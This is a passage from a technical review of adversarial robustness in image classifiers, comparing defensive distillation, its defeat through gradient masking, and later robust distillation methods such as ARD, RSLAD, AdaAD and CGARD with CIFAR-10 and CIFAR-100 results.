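| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. At t = 20, it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on the digits and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also protects against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single large step.

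In hindsight, the original finding that the attack's gradients had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰ looks suspicious. The network could still distinguish a 7 from a 1, so its output had to change steeply somewhere between them.

### Why the defence failed

A higher temperature makes the derivatives smaller only if the logits stay the same, but training changes the logits. To give confident answers at temperature t, a network learns logits about t times larger than usual. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary digit classifier and 482 in one distilled at t = 100. When the temperature goes back to 1, the softmax no longer divides these large logits by t.

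The invented teacher from the first section has logits of 6, 4 and −2 for cat, dog and truck. Defensive distillation at t = 100 would produce logits of roughly 600, 400 and −200. At temperature 1, the probability of "dog" is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both this probability and the attacker's gradient to zero. But the decision boundary doesn't move, because all the logits grow by the same factor.

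The attacker can therefore divide the logits by 100 before the softmax and recover a usable gradient. With this change and two minor ones, Carlini and Wagner's version of the pixel attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digit images against the distilled network and altered 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. Distillation clearly hadn't made the network safer, but the comparison doesn't prove that it made the network less safe, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

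Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced three new attacks, which respectively limit the number of altered pixels, the overall length of the perturbation and its largest change to any value. All three succeeded on every image they tried against defensively distilled networks. On CIFAR-10, with a randomly chosen target class, distillation raised the average perturbation needed by the third attack from 0.013 to 0.023, still below the usual epsilon of 8/255, or 0.031. Retraining at temperatures from 1 to 100 had almost no effect on the length of the perturbation needed on the digits (a correlation of −0.05), although the older attack failed more often as the temperature rose.

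Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They computed adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, then gave them to the distilled network. When the confidence was high enough, all of them fooled it too. Athalye and colleagues later listed this kind of success as one of the signs of gradient masking. Dividing the logits by t did not make the fast gradient sign attack work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

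The masking comes from training both networks at a high temperature. In ordinary distillation the teacher normally trains at temperature 1, so a student that matches it has logits of normal size, even if the matching is done at a high temperature. Such a student shouldn't even appear robust. This fits the results of Goldblum and colleagues, who distilled a small student at t = 30 from an ordinary ResNet-18 (about 11.2 million parameters) and measured 0.0% robust accuracy. A student with the teacher's own architecture did no better, so soft labels from a teacher that is not robust do not make a student robust.

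### Clean distillation from a robust teacher

Goldblum and colleagues then replaced the ordinary teacher with an adversarially trained one. The student, the 2.3-million-parameter MobileNetV2, was still trained without attacked images. They also tried two versions of a much larger teacher, WideResNet-34-10, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, a variant whose loss adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to a penalty on the divergence between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions.

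The accuracies below are percentages, with epsilon at 8/255 for robust accuracy.

| Data and teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, PGD-20 | Student, clean | Student, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.75 | 0.0 | 93.53 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 76.54 | 44.46 | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained WideResNet | 84.41 | 45.75 | 92.49 | 5.46 |
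| CIFAR-10, TRADES WideResNet | 84.92 | 56.61 | 85.60 | 21.69 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarially trained WideResNet | 59.90 | 28.36 | 25.54 | 1.30 |

A student can inherit robustness from its teacher while training only on clean images. The ResNet-18's student kept about 86% of its teacher's robust accuracy, and training it took about an eighth as long as adversarial training. But a more robust teacher did not always produce a more robust student. The adversarially trained WideResNet was slightly more robust than the ResNet-18, yet its student inherited almost none of that robustness.

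That student's clean accuracy is 92.49%, eight points above the teacher's and close to that of a student with an ordinary teacher. It therefore seems to have learned an ordinary, fragile classifier from the WideResNet's labels. Those labels record how the teacher classifies each training image but contain very little information about how it classifies nearby inputs, so many different functions fit them. The next section discusses why some teachers' labels lead to a robust function and others don't.

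The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret because the student, with a clean accuracy of 25.54%, had hardly learned the task. Its lack of robustness is therefore weak evidence about whether students inherit robustness. Giving the true labels a weight of 5% in the loss raised clean accuracy to 75.94% but lowered robust accuracy to 0.02%.

Even in the favourable case, inherited robustness is fragile. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the true labels a weight of 1%, the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 teacher's student fell from 38.21% to 28.36%, while its clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 82.93%. Temperature mattered much less. Robust accuracy was 35.44% at t = 1 and between 38.2% and 38.7% at every setting from 10 to 100.

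Data augmentation helped more. Robust accuracy was 32.05% without it, 35.39% with random horizontal flips, 37.31% with random crops, and 38.21% with both. This makes sense if the student was trained on too few of the teacher's outputs around each image, since each shifted or mirrored copy adds another. Following the same logic, Goldblum and colleagues added adversarial examples computed against the teacher, so that the student could learn to match the teacher's outputs on them. This slowed training greatly, and robust accuracy reached only 38.33%, which suggests that the inputs that are difficult for the teacher are not the ones the student most needs to train on.

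These inherited robustness figures come only from PGD-20. Goldblum and colleagues ran longer attacks on their adversarially distilled students but report none for the cleanly distilled ones. Later researchers developed more elaborate ways to transfer robustness using clean inputs, such as matching the teacher's gradients or internal features. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) describes these methods as avoiding the computationally intensive attack during training but losing some robustness.

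### Adversarially robust distillation, step by step

Goldblum and colleagues call their alternative Adversarially Robust Distillation, or ARD. It trains the student on attacks against the student itself and uses the teacher only to say what the right answer is:

loss = a · t² · KL(S(x + δ), T(x)) + (1 − a) · cross-entropy(S(x), y)

δ is the perturbation of size at most ε that maximizes the cross-entropy between S(x + δ) and the true label y. In the KL term, S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature t.

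1. Take a batch of clean images and obtain the teacher's soft labels for them.
2. Attack the current student on each image with ten steps of PGD, using a step size of 2/255 and an epsilon of 8/255.
3. Run the student on the attacked images and compute the loss against the teacher's labels for the clean ones.
4. Change the student's weights to reduce this loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch, for 200 passes through the data.

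The teacher never receives an attacked image, so its soft labels can be computed and stored before training begins. (Random crops and flips complicate this, since each altered copy needs its own labels.)

Suppose the teacher gives a clean picture probabilities of 0.88 for cat, 0.10 for dog and 0.02 for truck, and the student gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. At temperature 1 their divergence is 0.002, so clean distillation on this image would barely change the student. If an attack then changes the student's output to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the divergence from the teacher's clean output rises to 0.94, about 400 times larger. Training on the attacked image therefore gives the student a strong correction on an input that clean distillation would never include.

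Goldblum and colleagues tried several changes to this recipe, which they describe without giving figures:

- A further term that matches student and teacher on clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply lowered robust accuracy.
- A cross-entropy term on the attacked images also reduced robustness.
- Using the teacher's output on the attacked image as the target lowered both accuracies.
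- Choosing the perturbation to maximize the divergence from the teacher, instead of the cross-entropy, lowered clean accuracy and did not help robust accuracy.

Some later methods nevertheless bring the teacher into the attack, with better results.

### How much comes from the attacked inputs

The next table compares ways of training MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the PGD-20 attack, and a = 1 unless the table gives another value.

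| Training | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation, ordinary ResNet-18 teacher | 93.53 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50 | 46.90 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.59 | 44.79 |
| ARD, TRADES WideResNet teacher | 82.63 | 50.42 |
| ARD, same teacher, a = 0.95 | 84.70 | 46.28 |
| ARD, adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher | 79.47 | 50.22 |
| ARD, ordinary ResNet-18 teacher | 84.18 | 44.61 |
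| ARD, ordinary WideResNet teacher | 84.43 | 42.51 |

ARD with the TRADES teacher scores 2.1 points higher than adversarial training on clean images and 3.5 points higher under attack. Compared with TRADES, it scores 5.6 points higher under attack but one point lower on clean images. Lowering the parameter a to 0.95 puts it just over a point ahead of TRADES on both measures.

ARD also passes on the kind of robustness the two WideResNets have, which clean distillation failed to transfer. With the same TRADES teacher, the student reached 21.69% robust accuracy when distilled on clean inputs and 50.42% when distilled on attacked ones.

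The runs with ordinary teachers separate the effect of the attacked inputs from that of a robust teacher. For the two ResNet-18 teachers, the student's robust accuracy was:

| | Student sees clean images | Student sees attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 0.0 | 44.61 |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 38.21 | 50.22 |

A teacher with no robustness can thus produce a fairly robust student, because the teacher only labels clean images, on which it is 94.75% accurate, and the student learns robustness by training on attacked inputs. Either a robust teacher or attacked inputs can provide most of the final robustness alone, though this may depend on the teacher. But attacked inputs are more dependable, since clean distillation failed with the WideResNets and ARD did not.

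Once the student trains on attacked images, a robust teacher raises robust accuracy by 5.6 points with ResNet-18 and lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points. A student with an ordinary teacher is slightly less robust than one with no teacher (44.61% against 46.90%), but 3.7 points more accurate on clean images. Without a robust teacher, ARD therefore changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy, with no clear gain in robustness over adversarial training.

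The results on CIFAR-100 are similar to those of the TRADES runs on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training, MobileNetV2 reached 55.62% clean accuracy and 22.80% robust accuracy. With ARD from the adversarially trained WideResNet (a = 0.93, t = 5), it reached 55.47% and 27.64%. That robust accuracy is close to the teacher's 28.36%, although distillation from the same teacher on clean images had transferred almost no robustness.

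### Students that outdo their teachers

With ARD, a MobileNetV2 student reached 50.22% robust accuracy, compared with 44.46% for its adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher, despite having about a fifth as many parameters. To test whether the change of architecture caused the gain, Goldblum and colleagues distilled each network into a new network with the same architecture. ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 76.54% to 79.49%, and its robust accuracy from 44.46% to 51.21%. MobileNetV2 gained much less, with clean accuracy rising from 80.50% to 81.22% and robust accuracy from 46.90% to 47.95%.

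The large gain may be due more to the teacher than to ARD. Oddly, this ResNet-18 was worse on both measures than the much smaller MobileNetV2 after the same kind of training. In *CARD*, a recent comparison of distillation methods, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 82.50% clean accuracy and 51.53% under PGD-20 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The earlier teacher was probably poorly trained and therefore easy for its student to overtake. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, no ARD student was as robust as its teacher.

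Small gains such as MobileNetV2's single point also call for some caution, because Goldblum and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. When they varied ARD's temperature from 1 to 50, robust accuracy ranged from 48.77% to 50.42% with no trend, so a difference of about a point may be chance. The main result comes from the best of these five settings, t = 30. The other four average about 49.1%, and using that figure instead would reduce ARD's lead over adversarial training from 3.5 points to 2.2.

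### Trading robust accuracy for clean accuracy

Giving the true labels more weight or using a weaker attack in training can raise ARD's clean accuracy. The first table shows results for different values of the weight a. The cleanly distilled student's teacher is the adversarially trained ResNet-18, while the ARD student's is the TRADES WideResNet, so results are best compared within a column.

| a | Clean distillation, clean | Clean distillation, PGD-20 | ARD, clean | ARD, PGD-20 |
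|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76.86 | 38.21 | 82.63 | 50.42 |
| 0.95 | 91.58 | 9.65 | 84.70 | 46.28 |
| 0.90 | 92.34 | 7.96 | 86.58 | 41.16 |
| 0.70 | 92.33 | 7.54 | 90.57 | 25.18 |
| 0.50 | 92.14 | 2.73 | 83.00 | 13.09 |

A 5% weight on the true labels removes three quarters of the cleanly distilled student's robustness but only a twelfth of the ARD student's. In ARD the student keeps seeing attacked images whatever the weight, so the true labels can't easily pull it back to an ordinary classifier. The price still rises as a falls. Going from 1 to 0.95 costs two points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, and going from 0.90 to 0.70 costs four. (The clean accuracy at a = 0.50 breaks the pattern and may reflect a failed run or a misprint.)

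Shortening the training attack has a similar effect:

| PGD steps in training | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.63 | 50.42 |
| 6 | 83.38 | 48.35 |
| 4 | 84.28 | 46.49 |

Training with a four-step attack gives the student almost exactly the same results as setting a = 0.95. Goldblum and colleagues recommend the four-step attack because it also saves time. Training with it takes five gradient computations per image, including the one that updates the weights, compared with eleven for a ten-step attack.

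### Training time and Fast-ARD

Each student in the next table trained on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and received 200 weight updates per training image. All the distilled students had the TRADES WideResNet as their teacher.

| Training of MobileNetV2 | Hours | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean distillation | 5.13 | 85.60 | 21.69 |
| Adversarial training | 41.09 | 80.50 | 46.90 |
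| ARD | 41.06 | 82.63 | 50.42 |
| Fast-ARD, m = 4 | 5.15 | 83.51 | 37.07 |
| Fast-ARD, m = 8 | 5.10 | 76.38 | 36.85 |

ARD takes as long as adversarial training, so the teacher adds no measurable time and nearly all the extra time comes from the attack. These figures don't include training the robust teacher, which is a much larger network. ARD therefore keeps training time per student low only if a robust teacher already exists or will be used to train several students.

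Fast-ARD borrows a shortcut from "free" adversarial training. Computing the gradient for the weights requires a backward pass through the network, and the same pass can also provide the gradient for the pixels. Fast-ARD uses both:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images.
2. Compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels in one backward pass.
3. Update the student with the former and the perturbation with the latter, keeping it within epsilon.
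4. Repeat on the same batch m times before moving to the next one, which starts with the perturbation left over from this one.

The number of passes through the data falls from 200 to 200/m, so the total number of updates stays the same. The student still trains on attacked images, but the attacks are weaker and it sees fewer different batches.

At m = 4, Fast-ARD keeps about three quarters of ARD's robust accuracy in an eighth of the time. Free adversarial training without a teacher did much worse, with 23.13% robust accuracy (82.63% clean) at m = 4 and 27.96% robust accuracy (72.30% clean) at m = 8. The teacher adds 14 points of robust accuracy at m = 4 but only 3.5 points to full adversarial training, so its labels seem to matter most when the attacks are poor.

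Fast-ARD produced a more robust student than clean distillation from the WideResNet teachers, but a student cleanly distilled from the ResNet-18 teacher reached 38.21% robust accuracy, compared with 37.07% for Fast-ARD. This contradicts Goldblum and colleagues' claim that Fast-ARD produces a more robust student than their best clean distillation in the same time. Fast-ARD is still the better choice, because its student is almost seven points more accurate on clean images and its result doesn't depend on finding a teacher whose robustness happens to transfer.

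### ARD under AutoAttack

These PGD-20 results date from 2019, before AutoAttack existed. Goldblum and colleagues also tested the ARD student of the TRADES teacher against stronger versions of PGD. Its robust accuracy was 50.42% under the standard test, 49.98% after 1,000 steps, and 50.30% with 20 steps and 100 random restarts. It therefore held up far better under long attacks than the Soft Randomization student did at low noise. But these attacks all follow the gradient, so the results can't rule out gradient masking.

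Li and colleagues retrained ARD students and tested them with the standard AutoAttack at the same epsilon of 8/255. Their teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 with 54.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, which they had trained with ST, a newer form of adversarial training. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Student and training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, adversarial training | 79.99 | 49.23 | 45.11 |
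| MobileNetV2, TRADES | 80.98 | 49.97 | 46.51 |
| MobileNetV2, ST | 80.05 | 51.97 | 47.12 |
| MobileNetV2, ARD | 81.80 | 52.50 | 48.67 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 82.50 | 51.53 | 48.04 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 82.17 | 52.21 | 49.18 |
| ResNet-18, ST | 83.43 | 53.72 | 50.01 |
| ResNet-18, ARD | 83.29 | 53.65 | 50.01 |

After ARD, MobileNetV2's robust accuracy is 3.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, a drop similar to those after adversarial training (4.1) and TRADES (3.5). ARD still leads adversarial training by 3.6 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the ARD student scores 26.02% under AutoAttack, against 23.25% for adversarial training and 23.18% for TRADES. The transfer tests also show no sign of gradient masking. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the ARD student kept at least 39% accuracy on adversarial examples computed on other robust networks, but only 31.54% under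 PGD-20 applied directly to it, as expected if its gradients are informative.

How much a robust teacher helps depends on the student's size. On MobileNetV2, ARD beats every method that doesn't use a teacher, but on the larger ResNet-18 it only ties with ST, which has no teacher. A better training objective helped that network as much as a robust teacher did.

Other measurements of ARD are less favourable. *DARD* (2025) reports 45.78% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-56 teacher. Lee and Chung used two of the most robust published networks as teachers, with 73.71% and 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their MobileNetV2 students reached 41.24% and 41.47%, no better than adversarial training without a teacher (41.54%) and about five points below TRADES (46.50%).

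Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 student reached 48.78% with a teacher better suited to distillation, compared with 40.85% for adversarial training and 46.46% for TRADES. Their adversarial training baseline is seven points below the 48.04% that Li and colleagues report for ResNet-18, so only comparisons within each paper are safe. In Lee and Chung's experiments, distillation improved on adversarial training by eight points or not at all, depending on the teacher.

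## Which teacher signal makes adversarial distillation work?

ARD uses the teacher's probabilities for the clean image as the target and doesn't use the teacher in the attack. Later methods changed the target, the attack or both. In the table, S, T, x, y and δ have the same meanings as before, and CE is cross-entropy. The teacher comes first in the KL terms, as in most of the newer papers.

| Method | The attack maximizes | The student minimizes |
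|---|---|---|
| ARD, 2019 | CE(y, S(x + δ)) | KL(T(x), S(x + δ)) |
| RSLAD, 2021 | KL(T(x), S(x + δ)) | KL(T(x), S(x + δ)) |
| IAD, 2021 | CE(y, S(x + δ)) | a loss like ARD's, in which the teacher's weight varies by image |
| AKD, 2022 | CE(y, S(x + δ)) | CE(α·T(x + δ) + (1 − α)·y, S(x + δ)) |
| AdaAD, 2023 | KL(T(x + δ), S(x + δ)) | KL(T(x + δ), S(x + δ)) |
| CGARD, 2026 | D(S(x + δ), T(x + δ′)), over both δ and δ′ | (1 − a)·KL(T(x + δ′), S(x + δ)) + a·KL(T(x + δ), S(x + δ)) |

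D is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. Several of these methods also have a term for clean images. According to Lee and Chung, researchers usually switch it off because it lowers robust accuracy more than it raises clean accuracy.

### Bringing the teacher into the attack

Zi and colleagues' RSLAD (Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation) drops the true label everywhere. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, give its full loss, which with the teacher put first reads

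loss = (1 − λ) · KL(T(x), S(x)) + λ · KL(T(x), S(x + δ))

ARD uses the true label in the first term of its loss, and RSLAD also changes the attack. On a cat image, an attack on the true label succeeds by lowering the probability of "cat", while RSLAD's attack can also succeed by changing the relative probabilities of "dog" and "truck". The student therefore has to match all of the teacher's probabilities under attack. Goldblum and colleagues had tried such an attack without any gain in robustness, so it wasn't obvious that this would help.

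In AdaAD, by Huang and colleagues, the teacher also processes the attacked image. The search looks for the perturbation that makes the student's and teacher's outputs differ most, and the student is then trained to match the teacher's output at that point. The search does not favor a perturbation that makes both networks split their probability between cat and dog in the same way, because the student would have nothing to correct. AdaAD needs more computation because every attack step requires a gradient through the large teacher. On one A6000 graphics card, Lee and Chung measured 17.8 passes through CIFAR-10 per hour for ARD, 10.9 for RSLAD and 1.2 for AdaAD. At those rates, their 200 passes would take about 11 hours, 18 hours and nearly 7 days. Peak memory rose from 4.7 gigabytes with ARD and RSLAD to 26.8 with AdaAD.

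IAD, by Zhu and colleagues, addresses the risk that a teacher may be wrong about images crafted to fool the student. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each attacked image and weights the distillation loss accordingly. Where the teacher seems unreliable, training relies more on the student's own predictions.

### Mixing, early stopping and ensembles

Maroto and colleagues' method, AKD, deals with the teacher's mistakes by blending its output on the attacked image with the true label. The teacher's share of the blend is α. The student best meets its training objective by matching the blend, so any α above zero penalizes overconfidence. With a robust teacher, the student was most robust at a high α, with only a little of the true label. The blend needed more of the true label when the teacher was an ordinary one, because otherwise the student also picked up the teacher's weakness to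 attacks.

The teachers and students were all ResNet-18 networks, so these results concern the training signal, not compression. All figures are percentage accuracies at an epsilon of 8/255.

| Teachers | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 84.22 | 46.99 | 56.91 | 19.67 |
| One ordinary | 86.28 | 44.63 | 62.09 | 19.56 |
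| Four ordinary | 87.27 | 43.36 | 63.72 | 20.85 |
| One trained on a one-step attack | 83.80 | 47.05 | 58.38 | 23.44 |
| Four trained on a one-step attack | 84.05 | 47.51 | 58.79 | 24.64 |
| One trained on seven-step PGD | 82.70 | 47.66 | 56.87 | 24.61 |
| Four trained on seven-step PGD | 82.96 | 47.96 | 58.34 | 24.93 |

On CIFAR-10, the best single teacher adds only 0.7 points of robust accuracy. Even that small gain is probably overstated, because Maroto and colleagues tuned the mixing weight and the teacher's stopping point to maximize robust accuracy. Tuning is less likely to explain the five-point gain on CIFAR-100. They suggest that soft labels are more useful there because many of the 100 classes resemble each other.

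Averaging the outputs of four teachers can add another one or two points, but four ordinarily trained teachers lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Maroto and colleagues count adversarial training with a one-step attack as taking twice as much computation as ordinary training, and training with seven-step PGD as taking eight times as much. Training four teachers with the one-step attack therefore takes as much computation as training one with seven-step PGD. The four teachers' student is about as robust as the single teacher's, and one to two points more accurate on clean images.

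Maroto and colleagues found that stopping the teacher's adversarial training earlier made the student more robust, up to a point, but less accurate on clean images. They suspected that a teacher late in training memorizes its examples and becomes overconfident, which leaves less information in its soft labels. Later work on failing teachers supports this explanation.

### Teacher-favourable examples

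An attacked image shows the student how the teacher responds to a difficult input. CGARD, the newest of these methods, pairs that image with a second one on which the teacher does well (Li, Liu and colleagues, *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, October 2026).

1. Make two copies of the clean image and add a tiny amount of random noise to each.
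2. Compute how far the student's output on the first copy is from the teacher's output on the second.
3. Move both copies one step in the direction that widens this gap, staying within epsilon.
4. Keep the second copy only if the teacher's cross-entropy on it is no higher than on the clean image. Otherwise reset it to the clean image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then train the student on the first copy with a = 0.7.

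The case for the second copy rests on a bound on the teacher's stability. If the teacher's logits change by at most L per unit of perturbation, then changing its decision at a point takes a perturbation of at least −ln(e^CE − 1)/2L, where CE is its cross-entropy at that point. A lower cross-entropy raises this minimum, provided the same L applies at the points being compared. The bound covers only the teacher, so experiments are needed to determine whether the student benefits.

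CGARD's training loss is closer to AKD's than it looks. A KL term with the teacher first is a cross-entropy minus a quantity that the student cannot influence, so two such terms act like one term with an averaged target. Suppose the teacher gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02 on the clean image, 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03 on the attacked one, and 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01 on the favourable one. If every method found the same attacked image, the student's targets would be:

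| Method | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD and RSLAD | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| AdaAD | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AKD, α = 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| CGARD, a = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

CGARD replaces AKD's true label with a confident prediction from the teacher. With a ResNet-18 student, accuracy under AutoAttack was about 51.8% using either half of the target alone and 52.46% using both. Searching for the two copies jointly also helped, since accuracy was only 51.01% when Li and colleagues fixed the teacher's copy first and then attacked the student.

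### The methods on the same student

The next table shows the AutoAttack accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The first three columns of results come from Lee and Chung's weighting study, with the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy in the heading. The first two are averages over three runs, with standard deviations. The last column comes from Li and colleagues, who report a single figure per entry. The two papers' baselines differ, so entries in the last column are comparable only with each other.

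| Training | WideResNet-94-16 teacher (73.71) | WideResNet-28-10 teacher (63.38) | WideResNet-34-20 teacher (57.71) | Li and colleagues' teacher (54.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 40.85 ± 0.14 | 40.85 ± 0.14 | 40.85 ± 0.14 | 48.04 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 46.46 ± 0.57 | 46.46 ± 0.57 | 46.46 ± 0.57 | 47.63 |
| ARD | 41.66 ± 0.53 | 40.79 ± 0.40 | 48.78 | 50.01 |
| IAD | 41.80 ± 0.15 | 40.70 ± 0.10 | 48.67 | 50.10 |
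| AKD | 41.79 ± 0.12 | 40.95 ± 0.06 | 49.03 | – |
| RSLAD | 44.42 ± 0.34 | 40.57 ± 0.38 | 50.58 | 51.49 |
| AdaAD | 44.55 ± 0.17 | 43.27 ± 0.18 | 52.43 | 52.02 |
| CGARD | – | – | – | 52.46 |

AdaAD beats ARD by 2.9 points with the first teacher and 2.5 with the second, which is several times the variation between runs. RSLAD also leads ARD by several times that variation with the first teacher, but has no such lead with the second. IAD and AKD differ from ARD by less than the variation between runs. This makes sense for IAD if the teacher is nearly always right about the attacked images, because IAD's reliability weight then hardly varies.

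CGARD's lead over AdaAD is 0.44 points, reported without a measure of variation. Lee and Chung's deviations for the same student range from 0.06 to 0.57, so a single run can't establish a lead of that size. CGARD also had the highest AutoAttack accuracy with MobileNetV2 and with both students on CIFAR-100, by 0.49 to 0.72 points, and luck alone would rarely put it first in all four comparisons. But baseline results can differ between papers by more than these leads. The same researchers' *CARD* reports 49.18% for TRADES with this student, 1.55 points more than the table above, although the figures for adversarial training and ARD are identical in both papers.

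The choice of teacher matters more than the choice of method. Switching from the 63.38% teacher to the less robust 57.71% teacher raises every method's score by 8 to 10 points, while the best and worst methods differ by 3.8 points with the 57.71% teacher. Every method beats TRADES with that teacher, but no method in the table reaches TRADES with either of the two more robust teachers.

### Robust overfitting

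Much of the damage from a bad teacher happens late in training. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a later paper by the same two researchers, compared two teachers across ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD and a fifth method, IGDM, which also matches the teacher's gradients. The averages over the five methods, in percent, were:

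| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's PGD-20 accuracy at the end | Fall since the peak | Gap between training and test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.10 | 42.46 | 7.23 | 53.20 |
| 57.71 | 54.97 | 0.53 | 28.13 |

Adding the drop back to the final scores gives peaks of 49.7% and 55.5%. The less robust teacher's students therefore lead by 12.5 points at the end of training but by only 5.8 at their peaks, so saving the student at its peak would close more than half of the gap. In practice, this would require separate validation images, because choosing the peak on the test set slightly overstates it. Scoring at the final epoch probably also explains why adversarial training does so badly in Lee and Chung's comparisons.

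A teacher's overfitting passes to its student. Lee and Chung trained one ResNet-18 adversarially, saved it at its peak and at the end of training, and distilled each version into a new ResNet-18. The peak version reduced overfitting in its student, and the final version made it worse. This agrees with Maroto and colleagues' advice to stop training the teacher early. Teacher overfitting doesn't explain why the public teachers, which are very robust on test images, still produce poor students.

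### Is the teacher simply too large?

Zi and colleagues, who introduced RSLAD, found that a student's robustness rose with the teacher's size only up to a moderately larger teacher and then declined, an effect they called robust saturation. The usual explanation is a capacity gap, in which a very large network computes a function too complicated for a small one to reproduce, so the student cannot match its labels. On this view, the remedy is a medium-sized teacher.

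If only the size gap between teacher and student mattered, teachers of equal size should produce similar students. Lee and Chung tested this in their weighting study. They used six methods to distill each of 15 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard into a ResNet-18. The table shows eight of the 15 teachers, and its last column is explained below.

| Teacher's architecture and first author | Parameters, millions | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, average of six methods | Transferable images |
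|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson | 365.9 | 73.71 | 43.17 | 20% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi | 266.8 | 64.20 | 50.20 | 68% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Chen | 46.2 | 56.94 | 51.87 | 98% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Cui | 36.5 | 67.73 | 48.10 | 54% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Carmon | 36.5 | 59.53 | 48.50 | 65% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Gowal | 36.5 | 63.38 | 42.05 | 15% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Dai | 36.5 | 61.55 | 41.81 | 22% |
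| ResNet-18, Sehwag | 11.2 | 55.54 | 45.37 | 37% |

Across all 15 teachers, the student's average has a correlation of about 0.2 with the logarithm of the teacher's size and about −0.3 with the teacher's own robustness. With so few teachers, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The four WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same number of parameters, but their students differ by up to 6.7 points. The Rebuffi network is seven times larger than these four and a better teacher than any of them. The ResNet-18 teacher has the same architecture as its student, so there is no capacity gap, but the student still scores below TRADES.

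Lee and Chung call a teacher effective if its students beat TRADES by more than three points on average, and ineffective if they trail TRADES by more than three. Three of the 15 teachers are effective, three are ineffective, and nine are in between.

### Do the student's adversarial examples affect the teacher?

What did track the student's robustness was how the teacher reacted to images attacked through the student. Write δ_S for the perturbation computed against the student and δ_T for one computed against the teacher. Lee and Chung count a training image as transferable if

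KL(T(x + δ_S), T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x + δ_S), T(x + δ_T))

An image is transferable if the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example is at least as close to its output under a direct attack as to its output on the clean image. For example, suppose the teacher gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 on the clean image and 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 under a direct attack. If the student's adversarial example changes these to 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, the divergence is 0.49 from the clean output and 0.02 from the direct-attack output, so the image is transferable. If the probabilities are instead 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the divergences are 0.002 and 0.36, and the image isn't transferable.

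The student's adversarial examples rarely make the teacher misclassify them. The two ineffective teachers that Lee and Chung checked still classified about 99% of them correctly. Transferability here means that the examples make the teacher less certain. Across the 15 teachers, the share of transferable images has a correlation of about 0.94 with the student's average robustness.

They argue that a teacher that stays certain under the student's attack gives the student something close to a hard label, so the student loses the protection against overfitting that soft labels usually provide. To measure the effect, they trained students on different halves of the data and computed how much the students' outputs on attacked test images diverged, which they call adversarial variance. It was 0.006 and 0.027 for two effective teachers, whose students' robust accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points after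 its peak. For two ineffective teachers, it was 0.083 and 0.306, and robust accuracy fell by 5.4 and 7.0 points.

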